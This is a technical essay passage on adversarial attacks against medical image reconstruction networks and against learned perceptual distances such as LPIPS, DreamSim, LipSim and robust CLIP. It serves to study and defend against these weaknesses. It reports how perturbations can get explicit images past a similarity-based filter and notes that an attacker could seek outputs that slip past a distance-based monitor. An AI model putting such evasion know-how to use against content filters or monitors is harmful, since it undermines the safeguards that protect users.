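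The factor λ penalizes larger perturbations but sets no upper limit on their size. Antun and colleagues used values of λ from 0.001 to 20 for different networks, so the attacks did not share one input radius, and we can't use the results to rank the networks by robustness. The paper shows the damage mainly in pictures.

The researchers stopped their search for perturbations against Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, at three points. The smallest perturbation was invisible, yet it caused artefacts that a clinician would find hard to dismiss as unphysical. The largest distorted the scan so obviously that a clinician would discard it. A reconstruction closer to the clean one in L2 may therefore be more dangerous.

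With AUTOMAP, perturbations that looked like ordinary noise made a small heart symbol fade from the brain scan and then disappear. The rest of the output also became noisy, and L2 would mostly measure that noise. In a 128 by 128 image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 6.4, while erasing a 50-pixel symbol that is 0.5 brighter than its surroundings gives 3.5. Erasing a small finding adds little to L2, so an attack that maximises L2 could easily miss a perturbation that removes a tumour and changes nothing else.

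#### Details that should change the output

Antun and colleagues also added visible details, such as card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether they were still visible after reconstruction. Ell 50, a CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses, reproduced none of them. DAGAN, an MRI network, blurred them heavily. Deep MRI kept them clear, although its training images contained no symbols or text.

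A stability score would favor the wrong network here. If Ell 50 returns the same picture with and without the text, its output distance is 0, so it scores as perfectly stable even though it fails to show the text at all. Networks that did well with tiny perturbations tended to do badly with added details, and vice versa, as the trade-off between accuracy and stability would suggest.

In a third test, the networks received more or fewer measurements than in training. More data lowered the PSNR of Ell 50, its sister network Med 50 and DAGAN, while Deep MRI's improved. Antun and colleagues use PSNR only to follow each network as the amount of data changes, and warn against comparing it between networks that reconstruct different kinds of images.

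#### Are older methods more stable?

As a control, Antun and colleagues gave the perturbed measurements to older methods that rely on the sparsity of images, and these methods were hardly affected. But the attack had used the network's gradient to search for the worst perturbation for that network. The older methods may have different weak points, which this control would not reveal.

Darestani and colleagues (2021) compared the networks with traditional ℓ1 minimisation more directly. According to the review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, they found that both are sensitive to such problems, but that the networks were more robust. They also found that methods with better overall reconstruction quality recover small features more accurately. Similarly, Antun and colleagues had noticed that the networks that lost the added symbols also tended to lose other fine detail.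 Average quality is therefore some guide to how well a method recovers details, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular lesion is preserved.

*Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, another review, advises similar caution with learned and conventional methods. It describes over-smoothing that can imitate a sign of cancer in one part of the prostate and hide subtle findings at the prostate's edge. Blur barely changes L2, so L2 detects both errors poorly.

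#### Super-resolution

Super-resolution networks turn a small image into a larger one. Jun-Ho Choi and colleagues showed in 2019 that changes viewers hardly notice in the small image can badly damage the large one. They measured the damage by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR).

Bilinear interpolation is a useful baseline for such experiments. It computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, so an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 in the input changes no output pixel by more than 8/255. The PSNR between the clean and attacked outputs is then at least 30 dB. If a network's PSNR falls below 30 dB under the same attack, the network has amplified the perturbation. But PSNR doesn't show whether the damage is a faint pattern across the whole picture or a changed digit on a number plate.

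### False alarms and missed changes

A perceptual distance is itself a neural network, so an attacker can make it produce a large distance for a change that nobody can see (a false alarm) or a small distance for a change that anybody can see (a missed change).

It is easy to produce false alarms, in which LPIPS is high but the change is hard to see. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for perturbations that move an image's LPIPS features as far as possible within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Nearly all the perturbed test images had an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from their originals, a level that earlier work had treated as visible. They call the perturbation nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, which a viewer might notice in a clear sky.

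The evidence on DreamSim is stronger because the perturbations were smaller. In the LipSim paper, Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked 500 photographs with an ℓ2 limit of 1.0. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, this allows an average change of about two thirds of one step per 8-bit colour value. The average DreamSim distance between the original and attacked photographs rose to about 0.6, which is normally the distance between pictures of different things.

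Missed changes are also possible, though they have received less attention. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started from a plain grey image and adjusted it until its CLIP features resembled those of a photograph as closely as possible, but the result looked like noise to a person.

They also attacked a filter for explicit images, which finds the most similar picture in a labelled collection and copies its label. With DreamSim as the distance, an attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 reduced the share of explicit images the filter recognised from 95.6% to 5.4%. In 84% of cases, the nearest picture after the attack was harmless. The attacker knew the distance but not the pictures in the collection.

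### How often attacks reverse a judgement

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested distances on 12,227 BAPPS triplets for which all viewers had preferred the same version. For each distance, they perturbed the version closer to the reference until the other version was closer. Their main attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps along the gradient and could change each value by up to about 4/255. A second attack changes a single pixel and requires only the distance's output.

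The table shows the share of triplets on which each distance agrees with people. The post-attack figures are calculated from the number of correct judgements that the attacks reversed. DISTS is a learned distance designed to tolerate small differences in texture. AlexNet and VGG are the networks used in two versions of LPIPS.

| Distance | Clean | After PGD | After changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
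| L2 | 79.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 37.5% | 66.2% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 72.4% | 30.6% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 20.4% | 16.7% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 10.5% | 30.8% |

LPIPS is clearly fragile under both attacks. DISTS shows that a learned distance can withstand one attack fairly well and fail under another.

Under L2, by contrast, the attack can reverse only judgements that were close to ties, because L2 obeys the triangle inequality. If an attacker moves an image by an L2 distance of δ, its distance from the reference changes by at most δ. For a 64 by 64 colour patch, the PGD limit allows a δ of at most about 1.7. If the two versions are at distances of 6 and 10 from the reference, the attack can't reverse their order.

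The number of near ties varies between datasets. On 256 by 256 images, PGD reversed 6% of L2's correct judgements on the PieAPP dataset and 99.5% on CLIC, which contains compressed images. For LPIPS, the figures were 73% and 100%. A reversal rate therefore depends on how close the alternatives are as well as how fragile the distance is.

Ghildyal and Liu also ran the attack in the opposite direction, perturbing the version that people find less similar to the reference. LPIPS then rated that version as closer in 60% of the triplets it had previously judged correctly. This is a missed change in a relative sense, because the distance to the worse image fell below the distance to the better one but was not necessarily small.

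#### DreamSim and its components

Ghazanfari and colleagues ran a similar test on NIGHTS, the dataset of whole images used to train DreamSim. They perturbed the reference image with APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and left the two alternatives unchanged. The table gives 2AFC scores for increasing ℓ2 limits on the perturbation.

| Distance | Clean | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
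| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| CLIP | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5% | 72.3% | 42.3% | 11.8% | 3.3% |
| DINO | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% | 6.4% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

DreamSim combines the other three networks and has the highest clean score, but at a limit of 0.5 it is far more fragile than OpenCLIP or DINO alone. This may be because an attacker can move the combined vector by concentrating on CLIP, the weakest component.

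The choice of attack matters, as it does for segmentation models. At an ℓ2 limit of 2, DreamSim scored 52.7% under the momentum iterative attack, an older method, but 0.9% under APGD.

### Adversarial training of the distance

R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS trained on attacked images. At each training step, an attack perturbs one of the two altered versions to make the distance match the viewers' judgments as poorly as possible, and training then adjusts the distance to reduce the mismatch. According to the formula, training changes only the channel weights and a small network that converts distances into predicted votes. If so, the underlying AlexNet features remain as fragile as before, and training can only reduce the influence of the worst channels.

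The measured gain in robustness from R-LPIPS is modest. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on one of the two image versions being compared lowers the average 2AFC score over the six BAPPS test sets from 69.8% to 59.9% for LPIPS and from 69.2% to 62.4% for R-LPIPS. The scores under attack look high partly because 2AFC gives partial credit when a distance's choice matches that of a minority of viewers.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also ran the feature attack against R-LPIPS, and the distances stayed well below 0.5. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the 0.5 threshold comes from ordinary LPIPS and may have no meaning on the R-LPIPS scale. For example, if training halved every channel weight, all distances would shrink to a quarter but every judgement would stay the same.

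### LipSim's guarantee

LipSim replaces DreamSim's three networks with one whose features can't change faster than its input. Let f be this network, and suppose that it has two properties:

1. It is 1-Lipschitz, so ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ for any image x and perturbation δ, with ℓ2 norms on both sides.
2. Every feature vector has length 1.

The distance between images x and z is the cosine distance d(x, z) = 1 − ⟨f(x), f(z)⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Perturbing x changes this distance by

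|d(x + δ, z) − d(x, z)| = |⟨f(x + δ) − f(x), f(z)⟩| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ · ‖f(z)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

The first inequality holds because the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of the vectors' lengths. The second follows from both properties of f. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 therefore changes the distance to any other image by at most 0.1.

The distance between an image and its own perturbed copy has a tighter bound. Cosine distance between vectors of length 1 is half their squared L2 distance, so d(x, x + δ) ≤ ½‖δ‖². If the perturbation δ has a norm of 0.5, the distance can't exceed 0.125, which rules out large false alarms.

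The guarantee does not prevent LipSim from missing changes. A network that gives every image the same features satisfies both properties, and its distance is always 0. The bound also forces LipSim to give a low value to any change with a small L2 norm, visible or not. Suppose a faint spot covers 25 pixels and is 0.05 brighter than its surroundings in all three colour channels. Erasing the spot changes the image by 0.43 in L2 norm, so the LipSim distance between the two images is at most 0.094.

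#### Natural and certified scores

The same reasoning gives a certificate for 2AFC judgements. Let a and b be the two altered versions of a reference x. Their distances from x differ by |⟨f(x), f(b) − f(a)⟩|, and perturbing x by δ changes this gap by at most ‖δ‖ · ‖f(b) − f(a)‖. The judgement therefore cannot reverse if the perturbation is smaller than the gap divided by ‖f(b) − f(a)‖. For example, if the distances are 0.30 and 0.40 and the two feature vectors are 0.5 apart, no perturbation of x smaller than 0.2 can reverse the judgement. Unlike center smoothing, this certificate doesn't require noisy copies of the input.

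Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LipSim to imitate DreamSim's features and then fine-tuned it on NIGHTS. In fine-tuning, a margin setting determined how far apart training pushed the two distances. The certified score is the share of triplets for which the judgement is correct and provably stays correct.

| Dataset and margin | Natural score | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
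| NIGHTS, margin 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| NIGHTS, margin 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| BAPPS, margin 0.5 | 74.3% | 31.2% | 15.1% | 6.8% |

A larger margin strengthens the certificates but lowers natural accuracy somewhat. The certificates guarantee much less robustness than the attack results suggest. With a margin of 0.2, they cover 11% of NIGHTS triplets at a radius of 0.42, while 83% remain correct under the APGD attack at a radius of 0.5. The true worst-case accuracy could lie anywhere between those two figures.

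LipSim is also worse than DreamSim at recognising what a picture shows. Ghazanfari and colleagues classified photographs from ten categories by the labels of their nearest neighbours. With ten neighbours, DreamSim classified 99.0% correctly and LipSim 85.3%.

### Robust CLIP distances

Croce and colleagues instead retrained CLIP and DINO on attacked images and computed a distance from the resulting features. One of their two methods, FARE, trains the network to keep the features of an attacked image close to those the original network gives the clean image. It needs no labels or human judgements of similarity. The other, TeCoA, trains CLIP to classify attacked photographs correctly. Both methods used training attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

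They compared the results with earlier distances under the APGD attack, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 or an ℓ2 limit of 3. In the table, the ordinary and robust CLIP models use the same convolutional design, and "tuned" means further trained on NIGHTS.

| Distance | NIGHTS clean | NIGHTS ℓ∞ | NIGHTS ℓ2 | BAPPS clean | BAPPS ℓ∞ | BAPPS ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
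| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| LipSim, margin 0.2 | 88.5% | 23.1% | 46.6% | 74.0% | 5.8% | 15.1% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 26.8% | 15.8% |
| Robust CLIP (FARE), tuned | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

Robust training improved the clean scores of every CLIP and DINO model that had not been tuned on NIGHTS, although it usually lowers accuracy. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses features without visual meaning, so the remaining ones match human judgement better. This explanation is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it. On ordinary image classification, the robust models were less accurate than the originals.

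The robust scores on NIGHTS are credible. More attack steps hardly lowered them, an attack that uses no gradients did no better, and large enough perturbations brought them to zero, as expected. But no proof guarantees them, so a stronger attack could lower them further.

On BAPPS, even the best distance in the table scores only 30% under the ℓ∞ attack, which is worse than guessing. The comparisons in BAPPS are between different kinds of damage to the same small patch, so many of them are probably close to ties. Such close judgements matter when someone wants to know whether a reconstruction has become slightly worse.

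### What a fragile distance means for a robustness test

In these experiments, the attacker directly changes an image that the distance takes as input. An attacker of a model has less freedom, because they control only the model's input x′, and the distance is computed on the output f(x′). To exploit a fragile distance, they must find an x′ within ε1 for which f(x′) contains the right pattern.

Some models easily pass patterns from their input to their output. A denoiser that returns its input almost unchanged passes on almost any pattern. DAGAN adds its input image to the output of its other layers, so fine patterns in the input can pass directly to the output. However, its input comes from only 20% of the usual measurements, so patterns that those measurements don't record can't reach the network.

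A generator such as BigGAN is more restrictive, because it builds an image of 49,152 values from only 128 numbers. Near any output, an attacker can move the image in at most 128 independent directions. A random pattern would have only about 5% of its length along those directions. The patterns that fool a distance aren't random, so the generator might still produce some of them, but it may not be able to produce them all.

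The two kinds of error also have different consequences. False alarms make a model look less robust than it is. They can also cause an attack that maximises LPIPS to produce an invisible pattern in the output and miss the perturbation that removes a tumour. A certificate in a distance prone to false alarms remains valid but may understate the model's robustness.

Missed changes are more serious because they make a model look safer than it is. A model can pass the test even if some reachable output looks completely different from the clean one. An attacker trying to get past a monitor based on the distance would look for such outputs, although one who only maximises the distance would not.

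There is still a good case for learned distances, because DreamSim agrees with people far more often than PSNR does on clean images like those in NIGHTS. That advantage should largely remain if the perturbations are random faults or if the model can't produce the patterns that make the distance misleading. Robust CLIP keeps most of the advantage and is much less vulnerable to small perturbations. An ordinary LPIPS or DreamSim limit seems unwise as the only safety requirement mainly when the attacker has wide control over the output, when the acceptable change is barely visible, or when a small object matters.

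#### Adding a simpler distance

L2 is useful alongside a learned distance such as LPIPS because the two fail in different ways. An invisible perturbation with a small L2 norm can't produce a large L2 distance. If LPIPS is 0.6 while the average pixel has changed by less than one grey level, the LPIPS value is probably a false alarm, and someone should look at the images before calling the model fragile. If L2 is large while the learned distance is small, the cause may be a harmless shift or a change that the learned distance missed, so someone should look at the images in that case too.

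Attacks made for one distance also transfer poorly to the other. Ghildyal and Liu took 2,726 examples that had fooled LPIPS by moving pixels slightly, and these reversed only 4% of L2's correct judgements. Adding 20 steps of PGD against LPIPS raised that to 12%. An attacker who knows about both distances can target them together, so the risk could be higher than these figures suggest.

In Croce and colleagues' experiments with filters, a widely used detector of explicit images caught 28.2% of attacked explicit images, and their robust CLIP filter caught 82.8%. Requiring images to pass both raised the share caught to 91.0%, but it lowered the share of clean, harmless images that passed from 98.2% with the detector alone to 89.6%.

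L2 and a learned distance can both be insensitive to a small lesion. A simple remedy is to compute L2 separately in every 10 by 10 window and take the largest value, which is still a metric. In the earlier 100 by 100 example, deleting the lesion and scattering noise over the background both gave an L2 distance of 5. With windows, the deletion still scores 5, but the noise scores at most 1 because no window can contain more than four of the changed pixels.
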